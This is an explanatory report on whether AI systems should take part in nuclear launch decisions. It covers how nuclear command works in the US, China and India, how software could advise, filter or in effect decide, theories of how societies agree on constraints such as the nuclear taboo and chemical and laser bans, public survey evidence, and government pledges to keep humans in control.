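# Should AI Systems Ever Decide on Nuclear Launch? Moral Consensus, Constraints and Human Control

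## What does a nuclear launch decision involve, and where could AI enter it?

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In every one whose launch procedures outsiders know, a national leader or a small group of leaders decides whether to use them, and people pass the order down the chain of command. Several of these governments have pledged to keep the decision in human hands. Artificial intelligence (AI) could enter the process through the computers that already handle much of the information leading up to the decision, and that could handle more.

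The hardest case is when sensors report missiles heading for the country. If the report is true, the missiles will land within half an hour, perhaps sooner, and may destroy some of the country's own weapons before they leave their silos. But launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war. The leader has minutes to decide. How much of that work should a machine do, and could it ever make the decision itself?

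Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, communication links, people and procedures through which a state directs its nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, cites an estimate that the American version has perhaps 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. US doctrine separates NC3 from nuclear command and control (NC2), which is the exercise of authority over the weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan lists five NC2 functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces to carry it out. AI could enter through any of the four functions other than the launch decision.

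AI also needs to be distinguished from conventional automation, which was used in nuclear command long before machine learning. In a conventional program, people write the rules, and an engineer can at least in principle trace how an input led to an output. A machine-learning system instead adjusts a vast number of internal values until they fit the patterns in its training data. Herbert Lin stresses in his 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that people generally cannot work out the system's rules by examining those values. A program that raises an alarm whenever a radar return crosses a fixed threshold is conventional automation, while one that has learned from thousands of past tracks what a missile looks like uses machine learning.

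Either kind of software can advise, filter or decide. It advises when it gives a person a conclusion to weigh, filters when it determines what information reaches that person, and decides when its output triggers the next step without a person choosing it.

### From warning to launch in the United States

The United States has published more about its procedure than other nuclear states have. A long-range missile fired from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the American coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). If the president wants to retaliate before the attack damages US weapons or the command system, the military must detect and assess the attack, the president must confer with advisers and decide, and crews must launch the missiles within that time. After subtracting the time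 needed for mechanical and administrative steps, analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

Infrared satellites detect missile launches anywhere in the world, and large ground radars track the missiles as they approach. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current early-warning systems as semi-automated, in which computers help to detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the results. Machine learning could help to filter what those operators see. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators spend less time on false tracks. Machine learning could also search the sensor readings for unusual patterns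 that point to a faulty instrument. Filtering tracks is not a launch decision, but depending on the design, no human may ever consider a track that the software discards.

Next, someone has to judge whether the tracks amount to an attack. The American warning system draws on two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, an approach the military calls dual phenomenology. AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single picture. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 to develop technology for merging data in this way, partly to find connections that human analysts might miss. The output would be advice, but every later step would depend on it. It would also cover only part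 of the judgement, since whether a launch is a threat depends on political and military circumstances that may not appear in any sensor data.

If the warning still looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. They describe the attack, and the head of Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation. The president doesn't need any of them to agree. General Mark Milley, when he was Chairman, told Congress that he belonged to the "chain of communication" and not to the chain of command. The president's sole authority dates from a 1948 National Security Council policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule an order. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and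 AI*, a 2026 podcast discussion, the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi suggested that an advanced model inside NC3 could bring together intelligence and analysis of the opposing forces faster than a human staff, and perhaps more accurately. He was talking about saving a few minutes, which is a large share of the fewer than ten available.

The president chooses from a book of prepared war plans, which a military aide carries in the briefcase known as the "football", or asks Strategic Command for an alternative if there is time. Planners could use AI long before a crisis to help prepare those plans, for example to work out the best flight path for a cruise missile. During a crisis, AI could recommend which plan to choose. Vaddi imagines a system that flags targets as unimportant to the president's political aim or already destroyed by other weapons. This is again advice,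 but it also involves filtering, because a short list leaves other options out.

The president can always wait for better information instead of retaliating at once, because bombers can take off early and come back, and missiles on submarines would probably survive an attack. Many paths to nuclear use also begin without an incoming missile. The United States has never ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and a president considering first use might deliberate for days or weeks. The ten-minute figure describes the worst case, although some analysts believe planners built the whole system around it.

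To give the order, the president identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Secretary of Defense, or an officer in the Pentagon's command centre, may confirm that the order really came from him. Aircraft and hardened satellites help carry the order to the forces. Little of this requires the kind of judgement that machine learning might supply, though AI can help defend the networks against intruders, and Lin thinks it could help recognise people who are allowed near the weapons. Even so, Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle that a presidential order requires "positive human actions" to execute it.

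The launch crews are the last people in the chain. Bruce Blair, an expert on US command and control quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said they would carry out an order about a minute after receiving it. Land-based missiles would fire within two minutes and submarines within fifteen, and nobody could call the missiles back. No known system lets a leader ignite the engines by pressing a button. The human chain exists to pass on genuine orders and block everything else. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that past reforms, including sole presidential authority, aimed to prevent launches caused by rogue commanders or by mistakes in silos and on submarines and bombers.

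A machine could make decisions at this last step even if the president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi describes a president who approves "option 1A", an attack on another country's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike their targets, with software deciding where and when each weapon lands. No US nuclear delivery system works this way today, and Vaddi thinks the possibility is about thirty years away. His fellow guest Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, insists that a human make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons but expects that people would delegate many later ones, perhaps some of them to AI.

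### Chains of command elsewhere

China publishes principles, such as its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but few details of how it would order a launch. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) reconstructs its arrangements largely from secondary sources. Authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body. In a nuclear campaign, its orders would most likely go straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that would run a conventional war. China is also thought to be building up its early warning with new radars and satellites. The more missiles it can detect in flight, the more its leaders would face the choice an American president faces now.

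India described its nuclear command structure in an official statement in 2003. Only a Political Council under the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser supplies information and carries out the Political Council's directives. The government also reviews alternative chains of command for retaliation, in case an attack disables the usual one. India also has a no-first-use policy, so its doctrine puts less weight on launching before enemy missiles land. But its geography leaves very little time. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist quoted in *Американский Think Tank* from the Russian-language outlet RTVI, points out that neighbours such as India and Pakistan have far less time than the half hour available during the Cold War. He thinks hypersonic missiles and radar evasion could cut the time for nuclear decisions to three minutes.

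### Loops and delegation

Officials usually describe the human role in relation to a "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. In the missile-warning case, the software would respectively wait for the president's order, launch unless the president cancelled in time, or launch regardless.

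The phrase "human in the loop" is imprecise. Michael Horowitz, who helped draft the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, says the directive deliberately omits the word "loop". Saalman reports his view that the word falsely implies that someone supervises a weapon continuously from launch to impact. The directive instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". American officials still promise a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. Lin finds that this loop plainly includes the decision to launch, but that it is unclear whether it also includes assessing early warning or recommending targets.

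That gap matters because a government can delegate a decision without announcing it. Delegating a decision means giving a person or a system the power to make it, not just to advise on it. A government could do this openly by ordering that software decide whether to launch. Lin knows of no serious proposal for this and calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a caricature.

A leader can also use pre-delegation, which means granting authority in advance to launch if stated conditions are met. The Soviet Union built a partly automated version of this, called Perimeter. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that Perimeter would monitor for a nuclear attack and, if it could not reach the leadership, pass launch authority to a lower-level officer, so a human would still make the final decision. If software replaced that officer, the leader would have set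 the rule, perhaps years earlier, and the machine would decide whether the conditions had been met.

The third route leaves everyone's formal powers unchanged. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader, who approves or refuses it. A human is formally in the loop, but the leader knows about the attack only through the system, and people tend to accept computer output. If the leader approves whatever the system recommends, the system has in effect made the decision. The same software could advise one leader and in effect decide for another, depending on whether the leader has an independent source of information and enough time to use it. The system's design alone therefore doesn't show who is making the decision.

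### AI in nuclear operations in 2026

Public evidence suggests that AI is used around the launch decision but not in the decision itself. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said nuclear uses were still progressing, for example in the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

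Official statements suggest that AI will eventually do more than that. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and that he saw opportunities to bring machine learning into the nuclear systems architecture. He promised that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Six months later Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3 or into formal decision procedures. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless Shanahan meant "directly" in a very narrow sense. He himself expected AI to reach NC3 within the next decade, and there is money for it. The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of sustaining and modernising American NC3 at $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

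Saalman's survey, published in February 2026, is the most detailed across countries. For the United States it lists maintenance and diagnostics, including work on the Air Force's NC3 terminals and radios, and the use of OpenAI's models at the national laboratories. For China it lists radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. Indian officials rarely discuss the subject, and the Indian entries mostly concern manufacturing, surveillance and drones. Much of this information comes from technical journals, news reports and industry. Saalman says only that AI "may have been" integrated in some areas, so the survey is better evidence of where states want AI than of what AI does there.

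Rule-based automation has been part of missile warning since the Cold War, but software that learns from data appears mostly in development projects, such as Northrop Grumman's filter and the Defense Innovation Unit's plans, and in support work like maintenance. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (June 2026), based on contracts and commanders' statements, describes the growing use of AI to predict a launch and identify what the military could disable to prevent it. Planners call this "left of launch". The first step of the chain would then be to guess whether an adversary intends to launch, rather than to detect a missile.

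Large language models, which are trained on text and answer prompts in words, are spreading through government offices outside NC3. Their output could still reach a president. An analyst may use one to draft an assessment that feeds into a larger assessment, which ends up in a nuclear briefing that doesn't mention the model. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) said that the most serious nuclear risks from AI may come from its influence on what commanders believe, rather than from any direct authority over the weapons. A year earlier, he had proposed that, at a minimum, anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options should have to disclose it.

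## How do societies come to agree that certain acts must be constrained?

People who think software should never decide on a nuclear launch have different reasons. Some fear a malfunction, while others believe that only a human should carry the guilt of such an act. They can support the same rule without agreeing on the reason for it. Societies have reached similar agreements about poison gas, nuclear attack and blinding weapons, and political theorists have several accounts of how they do so.

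The accounts also bear on how long an agreement will last once someone stands to gain by breaking it. A constraint is a rule that forbids an act, or allows it only under certain conditions, and that people intend to keep even when breaking it looks advantageous. Many people can favour a rule without intending to keep it in those cases.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1987) started from the fact that people in a free society hold conflicting religious and moral outlooks. Only an oppressive state could make everyone adopt the same one. Rawls hoped that people could still share principles of justice if each group endorsed them for reasons within its own outlook, and he called this an overlapping consensus. In his model case, a religious believer supports basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration.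 A follower of Kant or Mill supports them as part of a general theory of how people should live. A third person has no wider theory but supports them because she thinks political values like liberty normally outweigh competing values.

Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that lasts only while it suits both sides. His example was a treaty between rival states. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would harm its own interests, and would drop it if circumstances changed. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other on similar terms. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to suppress heresy, so either would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. Rawls distinguished the two kinds of agreement by asking whether a party would still keep the rule if it became dominant.

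People can support a ban on being the first to use nuclear weapons in a war for different reasons. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, can accept it because even a small nuclear strike might lead to a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. A Kantian holds that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, and burning a city to make its government surrender treats its inhabitants that way. A Catholic in the just-war tradition believes that God forbids the deliberate killing of the innocent. A self-interested state may care about none of this and still support the ban, because it fears retaliation if it has nuclear weapons. For a state without them, the ban may be its only protection, as the political scientist Nina Tannenwald notes in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999).

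All four could sign the same text, but they would abandon it in different circumstances. If the state built missile defences good enough to stop any retaliation, it would lose its main reason for keeping the ban, while the Kantian's and the Catholic's reasons would not change. If the target were a warship far out at sea with no civilians near it, the Kantian and the Catholic would lose their strongest objection, and the utilitarian would have to rely on the danger of escalation.

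The state was only ever in a modus vivendi by Rawls's test, but the utilitarian is harder to classify. Rawls doubted that utilitarians could be relied on to support basic liberties, since restricting a few people's liberties might sometimes maximise total welfare. He hoped they would support liberties indirectly, as rules that do the most good over time. A utilitarian could support a nuclear ban on the same basis, but whether she still supported it in an emergency would depend on how strictly she followed her own rules.

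Rawls was writing about citizens of a constitutional democracy, who already share some habits of democratic argument, and he left relations between states for later work. Nuclear-armed states have much less in common. Much of their agreement is probably a modus vivendi, whatever their diplomats personally believe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people can agree on a decision without sharing the principles behind it. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994), he pointed out that judges who disagree about liberty or equality must still decide cases together, and quickly. They do so through incompletely theorized agreements, in which they agree on who wins and on a modest reason for it but leave the deeper theory unsettled. Ordinary politics often works the same way. People can agree to protect an endangered species even if one of them thinks we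 have duties to nature itself and another hopes the species will yield a medicine.

Sunstein also used the term for the opposite case, in which people accept a principle but don't agree on what it requires. He observed that people know murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. Legislators can pass a law requiring "a margin of safety" because nobody has had to say how wide the margin is, and officials who took no part in the bargain then have to decide. The principle that humans should control nuclear launch is an agreement of this kind, since its supporters can disagree about which steps a human must control.

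A government that wants a constraint can seek wide agreement on a vague principle or agreement on one specific act. Vague principles attract more signatures but leave most disagreements to be settled later. Rawls saw a related problem in that he thought agreement on principles of justice was worthless unless people also agreed on how to assess the evidence about whether anyone was following them.

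### How a rule spreads

Neither Rawls nor Sunstein explains where the supporters of a new rule come from. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divided the development of norms into three stages. They defined norms as standards of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states.

A norm emerges when committed people persuade others to want it. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. At this early stage, governments rarely adopt a new norm without pressure from their own citizens.

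Once enough states have adopted a norm, others follow quickly, often without any domestic campaign. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a norm cascade and found that it rarely began before about a third of all states had adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to reach twenty states, and some forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. It also matters which states adopt a norm early. France and Britain both made landmines, so their decision in 1997 to support a ban on anti-personnel mines counted for more than the support of a country that had none to give up.

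In the last stage, people internalise the norm and stop discussing it. Hardly anyone now argues about whether slavery is useful.

Early campaigners act from conviction, while governments that join during a cascade may want legitimacy, conformity with their neighbours or the good opinion of others. A long list of signatories may therefore include many who were never convinced. Finnemore and Sikkink also admitted that nobody had explained why cascades start when they do, and the one-third figure is a pattern they noticed afterwards in a small number of campaigns. Many norms never reach a cascade. The movement against alcohol failed, although it involved many of the same people as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage.

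One possible reason alcohol turned out differently is that norms spread most easily across cultures when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to harm is short. Finnemore and Sikkink take this suggestion from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck. Norms also do better when they are clear and specific, and in the nuclear case clarity may have mattered as much as horror.

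### Why a clear line is easier to hold

By about 1960 the United States could build nuclear weapons with a smaller yield than the largest conventional bombs. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling (2005) asked what could be so awful about using one. A small nuclear depth charge dropped on a submarine far out at sea would kill no civilians.

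Some people, he found, treated the difference between nuclear and other weapons as an axiom. Others argued that once a war had become nuclear, the weapons used would get larger, because there was "no natural stopping place". If two armies had tacitly agreed to use nothing above one kiloton, the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, each would have to judge in the middle of a battle whether an explosion had been one kiloton or two, and whether a two-kiloton explosion was a mistake or a test of its resolve. The losing side would have a reason to use a slightly larger weapon, and no particular size would be obviously too large. If the agreed limit were zero, both sides could see at once when someone had crossed it. Some recovering alcoholics refuse even one small drink for the same reason.

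People who accepted this argument came to oppose some of the least destructive nuclear devices. The neutron bomb kills with radiation at distances where its blast and heat are fairly moderate. Its critics feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use an ordinary nuclear weapon, blurring the line. Schelling also recalled a proposal from the 1970s to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed it without argument because they thought that even useful nuclear explosions were bad and should continue to be seen that way.

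Armies observe other all-or-nothing lines. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb air bases in China. Under the unwritten rules, Chinese bombing raids had to start in North Korea, so aircraft from Manchuria touched down on a North Korean airstrip on their way to attack American targets. The touchdown served as a line because both sides could see it, not because anyone could have thought it morally important.

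A drawback of a line like this is that it doesn't track how much harm an act does. Tannenwald warns that by condemning nuclear weapons so strongly, people may shield conventional bombing from the criticism it deserves. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) also argues that people had to create the nuclear line, and disputes the idea that it was simply there for rational leaders to find. Soldiers traditionally held that whether a weapon is good or bad depends only on how it is used, and for years many American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary by the same reasoning.

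### Nuclear weapons since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that leaders hold back because they expect retaliation. Tannenwald accepts that this explains a good deal about the United States and the Soviet Union after the late 1950s. It explains much less about wars against countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States had a nuclear monopoly at first and an overwhelming lead for years afterwards. In Vietnam it dropped conventional bombs with the explosive power of dozens of Hiroshima bombs, but no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan, and Britain fought Argentina over the Falklands, both without using nuclear weapons.

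Deterrence theory also has difficulty explaining why countries without nuclear weapons have attacked countries that have them. China attacked American forces in Korea, Argentina seized British territory and Iraq fired on Israel. The attackers may have been confident that their opponents would not use nuclear weapons.

Tannenwald explains the non-use of nuclear weapons by a nuclear taboo, the widely shared belief that using them is wrong in itself and not merely unwise. She distinguishes this belief from the record of non-use, which it is meant to explain. She doesn't claim that the taboo explains everything, only that the whole pattern can't be explained without it.

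Realists, who explain what states do by their power and interests, reply that the supposed taboo is hard to tell apart from prudence. A leader might hold back because of a shortage of bombs or aircraft, unprepared forces, hostile public opinion or the long-term consequences. Prudence is a better alternative explanation than deterrence because it also covers wars against countries that couldn't retaliate. Tannenwald answers that some of these practical worries may matter only because of the moral ones. A president has practical reasons to avoid outraging voters and allies, but they would not be outraged if they thought a nuclear bomb was just a large bomb.

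Some of the strongest evidence for the taboo on nuclear weapons comes from an official who wanted to end it. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, told the National Security Council that the moral distinction between atomic and other weapons was false and that the United States should break it down. Later that year he said that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Weeks afterwards Eisenhower approved a policy of considering nuclear weapons as available as other munitions. Schelling, who takes this story from McGeorge Bundy's history of nuclear decisions, doubts that the declaration changed much, because a taboo does not disappear when a government says it has.

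Dulles would hardly have complained about a taboo if equipment shortages had been the only obstacle. But his complaint doesn't show that anyone in the room believed nuclear use was wrong. A leader who respects other people's taboo purely out of prudence looks, from the outside, just like one who shares it. The two explanations may compete less than their defenders suppose.

Accounts differ about where the nuclear taboo came from. Tannenwald finds that the United States resisted it for years because American strategy relied on the freedom to use nuclear weapons, which counts against the view that the taboo merely served the interests of the strongest states. The pressure for it came from a grassroots movement, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations. Strategic stalemate between the superpowers helped from the 1960s, but a tentative taboo already existed by then.

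After that, the rule grew stronger the longer it held. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the atom against another. Schelling took him to mean that those years were an investment any president would hesitate to throw away. The superpowers also practised reciprocity, though the Soviet Union would not admit it. It officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft able to deliver conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless in a war bound to become nuclear.

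Low military value does not explain this restraint. Schelling says that nobody ever doubted the effectiveness of nuclear weapons, which makes the restraint more impressive than it would be for a weapon that generals did not want. We can't tell from the record how the rule would fare in the worst circumstances. States held back in wars they could survive losing, and the two superpowers never faced each other in the kind of military emergency that would have tested their restraint. The Korean War came closest early on, when American and South Korean forces were trapped around Pusan, but the landing at Inchon ended that emergency before anyone had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

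### Poison gas and blinding lasers

States have outlawed poison gas more explicitly than nuclear weapons, but they have broken that rule more often. At The Hague in 1899, governments renounced projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas, but several of them used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 again prohibited its use in war, although many states reserved the right to retaliate with gas. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them in battle, while Japan used gas in China. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention prohibited possession as well as use.

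According to Finnemore and Sikkink's summary, the political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that cruelty can't explain why people singled out chemical weapons, because they are no more terrible than other weapons that states continue to permit. High explosive, for example, also maims people and kills them slowly. Price gave more weight to the association of gas with poison, which was already forbidden. People found it easier to extend an old prohibition than to invent a new one. Schelling also notes that soldiers have traditionally despised poison.

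A simple line against using gas helped here too. Schelling notes that Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet", yet is not known to have proposed anything similar for gas when he commanded the Allied armies in Europe. Reciprocity also helped, since each side could expect the other to retaliate in kind. Gas is also an awkward weapon, because the wind can blow it back and masks and protective suits reduce its effect on trained troops, so an army that renounces it gives up less than it might seem.

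The worst later violations fit that explanation. Iraq used gas on Iranian soldiers and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s, and the Syrian government used it in the civil war that began in 2011. In both wars, many victims had little protection and little or no ability to retaliate in kind. The norm survived in that other governments treated these attacks as crimes, though sometimes late and selectively. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that after the Gulf War of 1991, existing rules on chemical and biological weapons helped states coordinate sanctions and intrusive inspections in Iraq. Writing a norm down can therefore help even when it does not prevent the crime.

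Governments agreed to ban blinding lasers before armies began using them in battle. In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban, and the United States, which was developing laser weapons, dropped its opposition shortly before the agreement.

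Horror probably mattered more in the ban on blinding lasers. Doctors could do almost nothing for the victims, and most people can imagine sudden blindness more easily than the effects of a new explosive. Armies also gave up little by accepting the ban. They had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier, and they kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs. Accidentally blinding someone with one of those lasers does not violate the ban. No government could expect to be the only one with blinding lasers for long, so its own soldiers' eyes were also at risk.

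The line in the laser protocol is less clear than "no gas", however, because it depends on what a weapon's designers intended, and a laser designed to disable a camera may also destroy a retina. The protocol's effect is also hard to judge, since nobody knows how many armies would have bought blinding lasers without it. The case is good evidence that governments can forbid a weapon early, when few of them depend on it, but poor evidence that they would forbid one they badly wanted.

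### Asking the public

If the nuclear taboo were as strong as the word implies, people would refuse to use nuclear weapons even when doing so would be useful. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this on a sample of Americans in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They described a plan to destroy a terrorist laboratory abroad and let people choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike. Different groups read different estimates of each strike's chance of success, with civilian deaths held equal. About 19% preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

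"Atomic Aversion" (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) concluded that the American public had only a weak aversion to nuclear use and mostly judged it by its military usefulness. Those who opposed it seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might later follow against America, which is a good reason, but a prudential rather than a moral one.

Four years later Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked about a far bloodier choice, modelled on the one that President Truman faced in 1945. A representative sample of Americans read about an imaginary war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground invasion, at a cost of 20,000 American soldiers, or attack an Iranian city from the air to force a surrender. For one group the attack was nuclear and would kill 100,000 civilians, and 56% preferred it to the invasion. For another group the attack would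 kill just as many civilians with conventional weapons, and 67% preferred it, as Sagan and Valentino recall in a later exchange with critics, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*

The eleven-point difference roughly measures how much the word "nuclear" mattered once the deaths were equal. It suggests that some people, though not very many, object to nuclear weapons as such. A third group read that the nuclear strike would kill two million civilians. According to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, almost half still preferred it, and 59% said they would approve if the president ordered it. Multiplying the deaths by twenty had little effect. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

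Sagan and Valentino concluded that most Americans had internalised neither the nuclear taboo nor a strong norm against killing civilians (quoted in *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, The National Interest).

The numbers behind that conclusion depend heavily on the choices the survey offered. In a further version of the experiment, Sagan and Valentino added a diplomatic settlement in which Iran's supreme leader would lose his political power but stay on as a spiritual figure, with immunity from prosecution for war crimes. Support for the nuclear strike fell to 40.3%, still almost equal to the 41.1% who chose the settlement, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*. Evidently, some of the people who would destroy a city to avoid an invasion would rather do neither.

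Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated part of the study in 2020, using the conventional bombing of the city and adding questions about law and ethics. Most respondents thought it wrong to target civilians, and Carpenter and Montgomery reached the more optimistic conclusion that a strong majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. The two results are more compatible than they seem, because someone can believe an act is wrong and still choose it when the question presents it as the only way to save 20,000 soldiers.

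The surveys are limited evidence against the nuclear taboo, because Tannenwald locates it mainly in international institutions, law and the thinking of governments, and she never claimed that everyone had absorbed it equally. Survey respondents also risk nothing and hear no arguments from allies or generals. But the surveys do weaken one popular explanation of restraint, that presidents have held back because American voters would not tolerate nuclear use. In a long war with many American dead, voters might well ask for a nuclear strike.

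### Leaving the landmine treaty

For several years the ban on anti-personnel landmines was the standard example of a successful norm. The campaign publicised photographs of injured civilians, and by May 1997 about sixty states supported a ban. By Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 124 states supported the treaty signed in Ottawa that December. The United States did not join, saying it needed mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink regard even this explanation as a sign of the norm's strength, because governments don't explain their decisions unless they think an explanation is needed.

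In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty. Russia had never joined and had laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. The five governments argued that the threat had grown since they joined and that their armies needed every available means of defending the frontier. A state can withdraw on six months' notice unless it is at war when the notice runs out, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. Ukraine, which was at war and could not withdraw this way, announced that it was suspending its obligations instead.

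Several of the conditions that sustained the other prohibitions were missing here. The likely enemy had not promised to give up mines, so there was no reciprocity to lose. Unlike blinding lasers, mines are useful to a small army that has to slow a larger one along a land border. The five states had also not been early enthusiasts. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, fifteen years after the signing at Ottawa. By then membership was normal for a European state and an invasion looked remote, so giving up mines was less of a sacrifice than it had become by 2025.

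The five states seem to have withdrawn more because complying with the treaty had become riskier than because their moral opinion of mines had changed. None of them argued that mines were harmless. They promised to keep observing the laws of war and to protect civilians, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, their need to say so means that the norm still influenced them somewhat. Not every exposed state left, since Norway also borders Russia and remained in the treaty.

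### "Terrible" and "never"

People who call an act terrible see a strong reason against it, but other considerations may still outweigh that reason, such as the prospect of 20,000 dead soldiers or an invading army. Agreeing never to do the act means refusing to weigh it against such considerations, even when they would favour doing it. This asks far more of people, who can be sincerely horrified by an act without agreeing to rule it out.

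Most states that own nuclear weapons have avoided promising never to use them, because deterrence depends on the threat of use. Tannenwald reports that the United States and other nuclear powers have consistently voted against United Nations resolutions declaring nuclear use illegal. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the World Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not reach a definite conclusion about extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake and its leader would be most likely to want to use them.

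## What have governments agreed about nuclear launch and AI, and what do they dispute?

Governments that refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons have been much more willing to promise that a person will decide whether to use them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states made such a promise between 2022 and 2026. But none of the nine voted for a similar demand at the United Nations General Assembly in December 2025.

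The governments that explained their votes mostly objected to something other than human control, and some of their objections were reasonable, so their votes were not necessarily hypocritical. Their promises also cover quite different things.

### Seven governments' pledges

In January 2021 a commission on AI and national security recommended that the United States and other key states declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists the official statements made since then.

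Britain made the earliest promise on the list in June 2022, when it committed in its defence AI strategy to "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems might use. Two months later Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, most states have renounced nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers it recognises have promised to pursue disarmament. In the paper, the three countries promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action that is "critical to informing and executing" their decisions about nuclear use.

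The United States adopted most of that phrase in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, but it promised a human "in the loop" and included decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. No other government on the list has promised anything about ending nuclear use. In 2024, a summit on military AI in South Korea produced a "Blueprint for Action" with the allies' wording almost unchanged, which Pakistan and the three allies endorsed.

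On 16 November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only pledge on the list that two rival nuclear powers made together. It is much narrower than the allied pledge because it leaves out everything that happens before and after the decision. Congress then used a third wording in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which requires "positive human actions" when the armed forces execute a president's decision.

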